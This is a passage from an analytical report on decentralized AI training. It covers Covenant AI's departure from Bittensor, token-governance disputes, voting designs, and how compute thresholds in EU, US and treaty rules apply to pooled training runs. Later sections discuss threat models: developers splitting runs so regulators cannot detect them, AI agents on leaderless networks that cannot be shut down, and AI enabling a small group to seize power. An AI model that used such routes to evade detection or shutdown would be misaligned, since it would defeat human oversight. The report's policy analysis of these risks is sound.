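Covenant AI ran three subnets: Templar for pre-training, Basilica for computing and Grail for later training. It finished its 72-billion-parameter model on March 10, 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, presented the model with Steeves, according to TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI’s TGIF*. TAO rose about 90% that month.

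On April 9, Dare announced that Covenant AI was leaving. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) takes its title from Dare's description of Bittensor's governance. Three people, known as the triumvirate, sign off on changes to the network's software. Dare said that Steeves effectively controlled all three and made changes whenever he liked. Steeves replied the next day to four more specific accusations, which The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) sets out:

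| Dare's accusation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended the flow of new tokens to Covenant AI's subnets. | He had no power to do that. He sold some of his tokens in the subnets because they weren't running, and any sale affects the flow. |
| He took away Covenant AI's control over its discussion channels. | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, and later restored the ability. |
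| He declared Covenant AI's infrastructure obsolete without consulting anyone. | He wasn't sure what this meant. |
| He used large, visible token sales to put pressure on the company. | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. |

Both men could be partly right about the flow of tokens. Anyone who holds a lot of a subnet's tokens can reduce its income by selling them, without any special privilege. But if the sales were as small as Steeves says, they could hardly have cut off the income altogether. The owner of another subnet, known as Fish, put the sales at roughly 5% of Steeves's token holdings, which is a share of a different total.

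Steeves did not answer the broader charge that he controlled the triumvirate. On the day Dare left, a new site called Tao Papers published what it said were documents from whistleblowers. Its central claim, according to Unchained, is that Steeves controlled the infrastructure used to propose, first sign and deploy 38 of the network's 41 upgrades since 2023. The other two signers allegedly approved them within minutes and without public discussion.

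If the count is right, Steeves started nearly all the upgrades. The count doesn't prove that the other signers would have signed anything he sent, since they could have discussed the changes privately first. But quick signatures are a poor safeguard if outsiders can't tell whether the signers examined the code. On paper, there was another check, a "senate" of the 12 validators with the largest stakes, which voted on proposals, according to *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit*.

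### The $10 million sale

Covenant AI's conduct made its complaint harder to take seriously. Within hours of the announcement, Dare sold the company's subnet tokens. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* cites two blockchain transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, together worth about $10 million. A wallet page still showed about 37,213 TAO, which suggests that Covenant AI had exchanged its subnet tokens for TAO, although some reports said it had sold TAO.

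The loss fell mostly on people who had backed Covenant AI. TAO dropped 22% by the next day, from $338 to about $262. MyToken's *Covenant AI Leaves Bittensor and the Ecosystem Takes a Hit* reports that the three subnets' tokens fell by between 57.5% and 68%. People who had helped to train the model and kept their Templar tokens therefore lost more than half of those tokens' value.

Fish said that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail, then given Dare the key to Templar for free. Steeves accused Dare of "malice and greed". The blockchain doesn't show either man's motives, and a founder who had really lost faith in the network would also have wanted to sell.

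Steeves, the developer known as Const, rebuilt Templar as Teutonic, the contest between separately trained models. The first model in the contest went up on April 13, four days after the announcement. But Dare still held the subnet's owner key, so the subnet, too, had a single point of control. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* reports that Steeves told people not to buy the subnet's token, because Dare might be able to drain the money they put in.

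Covenant AI said it would continue its work outside Bittensor. The quarrel broke up the organization most likely to train a bigger model, but anyone who had downloaded the finished one can still use it, since neither man can revoke the license.

### The reforms so far

Steeves responded to the crisis by letting token holders replace a subnet's owner. His scheme uses "conviction", a score based on how many tokens people commit to lock up. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* gives an initial takeover threshold of 10% in subnets more than a year old. According to Bittensor's *Releases*, the system arrived in July 2026, and an August update set the threshold at 18% for a single account.

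Token locking would have warned investors before Dare sold, because he would first have had to unlock his tokens. It gives little control to someone who contributes a server and sells their tokens to pay for electricity. An investor who has never trained anything can take over a subnet by locking up enough money.

Since October, subnet owners have also been able to set their own share of the subnet's new tokens anywhere from zero to 33% and change it once a week, as long as the people doing the work get at least 33%. An owner could therefore raise their share from 18% to 33% while cutting the workers' share from 41% to 33%. The workers have no vote on this, though they can take their machines elsewhere.

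The triumvirate's control of the software has proved harder to replace. The upgrade that introduced conviction still needed its signatures, according to Rao Foundation's *subtensor v431*. Steeves had promised a new system of governance for the summer, but Bittensor's *Governance Plan* still described it as unreleased in August, and none of the upgrades listed through October introduced it. Under the plan:

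1. One of up to 20 appointed proposers submits a change.
2. Two of the three triumvirate members have to approve it within a week.
3. Up to 32 reviewers then have one to two days to object. Sixteen seats go to the accounts with the largest stakes, and 16 to owners of the subnets with the highest token prices.
4. The change takes effect unless at least 51% of the reviewers vote against it.

With every seat filled, 17 objectors would be needed to stop a change, and anyone who didn't vote would in effect help it pass. People who supply computing power get no seats of their own. The roadmap would also let proposers vote to stop payments to subnets that abuse the system. Dare accused Steeves of using roughly this power, although under the plan Steeves couldn't use it alone.

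### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the number of parties in control. *Bittensor's Decentralized AI Network Is Growing, But Who Actually Controls It?* reports that the top 64 validators controlled all of Bittensor's payments in April 2026. Control would be fairly broad if those validators had equal influence, but the count would still be 64 if one of them had nearly all of it.

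In a 2025 study of the 64 subnets active at the time, Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun found that stakes and rewards were highly concentrated, and that rewards depended much more on the size of a participant's stake than on the quality of their work. The second finding is more serious than the first because the network is supposed to pay for good work.

In all such studies, it is hard to tell accounts from people. One person can have fifty wallets, which makes a network look more equal than it is. FlowSniper Research's *The Coordination Map* searched 8.1 million staking records for Bittensor wallets that seem independent but move together. The opposite error is just as easy to make, because an exchange may hold thousands of customers' tokens in one wallet.

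Another common measure, the Nakamoto coefficient, is the smallest number of parties who together control more than half of a network. For Bitcoin, it has often been two or three in recent years if each mining pool counts as one party. A pool combines many miners' machines and splits the income among the miners, and its operator usually decides which transactions to include.

But pool operators mostly don't own the machines, and miners can switch pools within minutes and lose almost nothing. When the pool GHash.io approached half of Bitcoin's total computing power in 2014, some miners left and the operator promised to stay well below that level. The same coefficient would be more worrying in a training network, because someone who has spent months helping to train a model they can't take with them would lose much more by leaving.

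Token voting tends to distribute power very unequally. In 2022 the analysis firm Chainalysis examined ten organizations governed by token voting and found that, in several of them, fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. That figure doesn't account for who actually votes or who can write proposals.

None of these measures would have detected the problem Dare described, because three signatures would have been enough to change Bittensor's software even if a million people had held equal shares of its tokens.

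### Votes by compute, by token or by person

Contributors could govern a model themselves, but they would first have to agree on how to count their votes. Suppose ten contributors, A to J, have 100 graphics cards between them, and the network gives each contributor one token per card. To pay for electricity, C to J then sell half of their tokens to A.

| | One vote per card | One vote per token | One vote per person |
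|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| C and D, each | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| E and F, each | 5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| G | 4% | 2% | 10% |
| H | 3% | 1.5% | 10% |
| I | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| J | 1% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Gini coefficient (0 means equal votes) | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Fewest people who can win a vote | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Only A wants to stop publishing the weights | Fails, 40 to 60 | Passes, 60 to 40 | Fails, 1 to 9 |
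| J's share after opening ten extra accounts | 1% | 0.5% | 55% |

Voting by compute keeps power with the people who do the work. Fake accounts don't add votes, because J's single card counts once however many names J uses. But A and B together can outvote everyone else, and a hyperscaler that joined could outvote them all. The network also has to measure the work reliably, and decide whether someone who left halfway through keeps their votes.

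Tokens solve that last problem because a contributor can keep them after leaving. They resist fake accounts equally well. But people can sell them, and those who need money soonest will sell first. In the example, A gained control without adding a card. An outsider with no cards could have bought the same tokens. Votes that people earn through computing and can't sell would prevent this, though A could still pay the others to vote a certain way.

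One vote per person is the only one of the three rules that gives contributors an equal say, but it is also the easiest to cheat. If J opens ten more accounts, J has 11 of the 20 votes while supplying only 1% of the computing. To prevent this, the network has to verify who people are, which makes it less open, as a whitelist does.

A compromise might be to weight each contributor's vote by the square root of its number of cards. A's share would fall from 40% to about 23%. But A could split its 40 cards among 40 accounts and get about 65% of the votes. Any formula that gives small contributors extra weight gives large ones a reason to pose as many small ones. Gauntlet's squared payments, by contrast, discourage splitting but favor the biggest participants.

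A network could instead require two majorities, one by cards and one by people. A and B would win the count of cards with 60% but lose the count of people by two to eight. J could use fake accounts to win the count of people but would lose the count of cards. Requiring both majorities blocks both kinds of takeover but makes any change harder to pass. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for decisions that people can't easily undo, such as the choice of license, but not for routine ones, such as adjusting the learning rate.

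### Who would carry out the vote

Contributors' votes have no force if the founders can ignore them. The contributors, or a body that answers to them, would need to control the software, the storage accounts and the money, and be able to dismiss the people who run the training. They would also have to vote on the license before anyone published the weights, because they couldn't recall the copies afterwards.

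A foundation can hold these things, but its directors don't have to answer to contributors. Bittensor already had one, the Opentensor Foundation, and the triumvirate came from its members. Steeves plans to dissolve the foundation and move its functions into the network's software, but people would still have to write that software and approve changes to it.

Chutes, another Bittensor project, has tried to limit what any one founder can do. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* describes it as a group of independent companies with no chief executive. A program on the blockchain locks up their funds and pays the team from the staking rewards. This should make a sudden sale like Covenant AI's much harder. It protects investors and keeps the team together, but gives no votes to the people whose machines do the computing.

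A co-operative would come closer to meeting the fourth test of a counterweight, a real say for contributors. Its members usually have one vote each and elect the people who manage its property. It also has to keep a list of members, which makes fake accounts much harder to use. The English trials by Belshaw and Watson apply this idea on a very small scale to running models that others have trained.

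Covenant AI's run had at least 70 participant IDs over its whole length, which would have been a manageable size for a training co-operative. But because of the hardware requirement, equal votes would have given control only to well-equipped owners. To give a say to people who supply text or are affected by the model's answers, the co-operative would have to admit members who own no suitable hardware.

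## What pooled training does to rules based on compute

Governments, like contributors, want a say over large models, and several of their rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Officials can enforce these rules fairly easily while a few well-known companies own the big machines, but supporters of pooled compute want to end that concentration of ownership.

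### Why regulators count computing

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three properties that make computing easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models:

- Detectable: a large training run needs physical sites that use a great deal of power.
- Excludable: governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers through export controls and licenses.
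- Quantifiable: the number of operations gives a rough idea of what a model will be able to do.

Regulators can also keep track of the owners because there are so few. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even if each combined all its sites.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which proposes a training method for consumer machines, describes the same concentration as a bottleneck to overcome. If that effort succeeds, some rules will stop working because, as Epoch AI points out, rules enforced through large data centers can't be applied to a model that people can train without one. As pooled runs grow, larger models will escape these rules.

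Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent way to check the operation counts that developers report. Thresholds would therefore depend on developers' honesty even if nobody trained models over the internet.

### The thresholds, and which runs pass them

The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds. PPC Land's *commission releases ai act guidelines* reports that a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from much of the documentation. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes the model poses a "systemic risk", so the provider must also assess and reduce its dangers and report serious incidents.

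The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

American thresholds are higher. An executive order from 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. The law requires transparency and incident reports, forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and carries penalties of up to $1 million (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). A Senate bill from 2025 also starts at 10²⁶ FLOP (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*).

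The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence, defined partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). It would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

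The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 has the lowest thresholds. As Rahman describes it, countries would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Main pooled runs above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty proposal, monitoring | 10²² | Researchers' proposal | All four |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ | In force | Consilience 40B, Covenant-72B |
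| Treaty proposal, ban | 10²⁴ | Researchers' proposal | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | In force | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause | 10²⁵ | Bill, not law | None |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | None |
| S. 2938 | 10²⁶ | Bill, not law | None |

The EU's lower threshold is the only one in force that any of these runs has passed, and it mostly requires paperwork. Covenant AI would have needed 21 times as much computing to reach the EU's higher threshold, and about 200 times as much to come under California's law. But under the treaty proposal, governments would have monitored all four runs, and a run slightly more than twice the size of Covenant AI's would be illegal.

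As time passes, a fixed threshold covers models further and further behind the frontier. GPT-4's training used about twice the EU's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 4's used 50 times the limit. If the largest pooled runs grow 3-fold to 20-fold per year, they will pass the limit one to three years after Covenant AI's run. A rule written for the most powerful companies would then cover networks still far behind them. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the limit to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. The Act allows updates but has no formula for them.

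More efficient training can keep a capable model below a compute threshold. Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4, but its training used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can designate such a model on other grounds, but its training compute alone would not qualify it. Efficiency has therefore already weakened the threshold more than pooled training has.

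### Who answers for a model with many makers

Each of the four main pooled runs had a company that organized it and chose the data and the design, so a regulator would have known whom to contact. Under EU rules, the responsible party is the "provider". When several parties develop a model together, the provider is usually either their coordinator or the group as a whole, depending on the circumstances and their contracts (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*). Covenant AI would probably be the provider of its model in the EU. Someone who only lent a server probably would not be, and neither would the website that hosts the weights.

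Teutonic, the contest on Bittensor, is harder to classify. Its 203 successive winners each trained an earlier winner's model a little further. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify a model become providers only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Few of the later winners can have come close to that, so the most obvious provider would be the contest's organizer. If a network had no organizer, it is unclear who would be legally responsible, but nobody has yet trained a large language model that way.

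The one-third rule also matters for pooled reinforcement learning, which usually starts from a company's model. A network could use up to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to improve Kimi K2.5 without becoming the provider of the resulting model. That is four times as much compute as Covenant AI's entire run used. The treaty proposal is much stricter and would ban fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make many more people liable. Besides imposing a pause, it would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. They could reach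 20 years in prison in some cases (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

If a pooled model had one of these traits, "develop" might cover a person who lent one graphics card, and "fund" might cover people who bought the network's tokens. A contributor to Pluralis's run held one of the model's seven stages, and it is unclear whether that would count as possessing the system. A court might well decide that a volunteer who knew nothing about the model's abilities had not been reckless, but few people would lend a computer if they had to rely on a court's decision.

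The bill's rules also depend on a company being in charge. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would have to submit a plan before they started and get approval before public release. Stan adds that any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a federal charter. Covenant AI could have applied for one, but a loose network with no legal existence would have nobody to sign the application.

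Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that repeatedly designs better AI was an important priority for the next Congress. When an interviewer asked how that ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, so the bill's broad wording on liability could reappear in the narrower ban.

S. 2938 would cover people who own or substantially modify an advanced system, as well as those who build it, and it treats open-source release as deployment. If contributors to Protocol Learning earn shares of a model, thousands of them might count as owners. That would matter only for a training run about 200 times the size of Covenant AI's, but Long has very large models in mind.

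### Detection, shutdown and the spread of capabilities

Kryś and colleagues examine how low-communication training could affect these rules. Their first concern is that it could make large training runs harder to detect. A threshold works only if somebody can see the whole run, and a developer who splits training across several sites or cloud providers may leave each one able to see only part of it. Kryś and colleagues think low-communication methods make this much more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

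A wealthy developer trying to avoid oversight is a more likely offender than a volunteer project. Volunteer projects have to advertise for participants, and Pluralis even showed its nodes on a public dashboard. A wealthy developer could use the same training methods on its own machines, so restricting public projects would do little about the main danger.

Even if regulators know about a network, they may be unable to shut down a model running on it as long as enough machines keep running. Kryś and colleagues think AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make this problem more serious. An agent on a leaderless network could keep acting while the authorities looked for someone they could order to stop it.

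Their third concern is the spread of dangerous abilities. They list pooled training as one possible cause, along with more efficient chips, better algorithms, and distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. Pooled training would matter most if companies stopped publishing weights.

### Reasons to expect a small effect

The most reassuring fact for now is that pooled runs are small. Anyone who wants a capable model without restrictions can download one from a Chinese company that is much better than anything pooled training has produced. Governments worried about uncontrolled models therefore have more reason to worry about open weights than about pooled training.

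Chips also remain scarce, and new training methods change how people can combine them without reducing the number needed. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to stay relevant, and they suggest extending them to the networking equipment inside servers and to the speed of chips' memory. But export controls mainly determine which countries get chips, so they don't restrict a group in a country where anyone can buy chips.

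Heim and Pilz think fears about decentralized training are overstated. They argue that governments could track large companies' chip purchases even if the chips went to many sites, and that cloud providers already know who rents large amounts of computing. If those providers shared information, a customer could not easily avoid notice by using several of them. This argument works well for large developers but is less relevant to home computers, whose owners don't rent computing and bought their graphics cards for games.

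Transformer's article also warns that reinforcement learning might make pooled training more practical, because it requires less communication between sites. The warning matters more now that developers rely more on the later stages of training. A rule that counts only pre-training would miss much of the computing that makes current models capable, both in data centers and on pooled machines.

### Seizing power and misusing models

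Strict control of computing also carries a danger. Kryś and colleagues note that wide access to AI could help protect individuals and nations from losing political and economic power.

The strongest form of this argument is about coups. People who seize a country or rule it by force have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, a few people in control of the best models might no longer need anyone's cooperation. The same systems could watch the population for signs of resistance, so the regime might last indefinitely. Regulation could make this easier by leaving only a handful of licensed developers and one government department with power over all of them. A government with that power can also choose who gets the best models. During the Fable 5 shutdown, the US government approved Mythos 5 for selected American organizations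 several days before the public got Fable 5 back.

Misuse, by contrast, takes only one person. If a billion people could run a model that helped them make a pandemic virus, and one in 100 million wanted to do it, defenders would have to stop all ten attempts. A company that discovers a problem can tighten its filters or close an account, but nobody can do that to a model that people run on their own machines. Users can also train away such a model's refusals.

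Both arguments concern models much stronger than any that pooled networks have trained. Covenant-72B adds very little to the danger of misuse when better models are freely available. It would also be little help against someone who controlled the best models in the world. If pooled networks caught up, they would become more useful as a check on power and more dangerous at the same time, so the choice between the two arguments would depend on other facts:

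- How fast defenders work. Open models trail closed ones by about six or seven months in hacking skills. If defenders can use the best closed models to fix most serious weaknesses in that time, wide access is much safer.
- Whether defense is possible at all. People can patch software within days, but they can't patch their bodies against a new virus, so biological misuse could justify restrictions even if hacking didn't.
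- How many independent groups control frontier models, and whether employees, courts and legislatures can still stop them. A takeover is more likely if one group is far ahead and answers to nobody.
- Whether weaker models would help people resist. They might be enough for independent advice or for checking official claims, but probably not for defending a power grid against the best hacking systems.

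Neither argument gives governments much reason to single out pooled training today. The argument about misuse applies first to the open weights that companies publish. The argument about concentrated power supports outside inspection of the leading companies at least as strongly as it supports volunteer networks, and inspection can begin before those networks catch up.

### What the remedies would cost volunteers

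The simplest option is to make whoever coordinates a run responsible for it, as the EU's rules mostly do. This would cover every large pooled run so far and exempt people who only lend machines. It would also exempt small projects if the threshold stayed at 10²³ FLOP, since fully training CrowdGPT's model would take only about a two-thousandth of that. But a larger project with a few unpaid organizers would face the same fixed maximum fine of €15 million as a company. Some organizers would give up, and others might try to build a network without a coordinator, the kind regulators could do least about.

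Governments could also require cloud providers to check their customers, much as banks do. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Most volunteers would never notice, because reaching 10²⁵ FLOP at the efficiency of Apertus's training run takes about 14 million chip-hours, while renting one graphics card for a month uses about 720. Mandatory identity checks for every rental would be more of a burden, especially for people who want to contribute anonymously. Kryś and colleagues think work on such checks is progressing too slowly.

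Rules about hardware could affect projects that have nothing to do with language models. The revoked American order applied to computing clusters only if they could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. Folding@home at its peak had about a fortieth of that computing speed, and its volunteers' connections were far slower than the order's threshold. A new rule based only on total computing speed might eventually cover a volunteer project that simulates proteins.

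The treaty proposal would require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. That would include the chips in many university laboratories and each eight-B200 server in Covenant AI's run, which is equivalent to about 18 H100s. A household with one graphics card would not have to register it.

Chips could also contain meters that count the operations the chips perform. Ansari reports estimates that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If governments required meters only in data-center chips, most volunteers would be unaffected. Extending the requirement to graphics cards would put government-mandated meters in millions of gaming computers.

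Kryś and colleagues also want more research on societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harmful uses of AI. This could include fixing widely used software and detecting new diseases sooner. It would take years and a lot of public money, and it might not be enough against the worst attacks. But it would restrict nobody and would help against misuse of any model, whoever trained it. Volunteers could do some of the work, as Folding@home's did in 2020.
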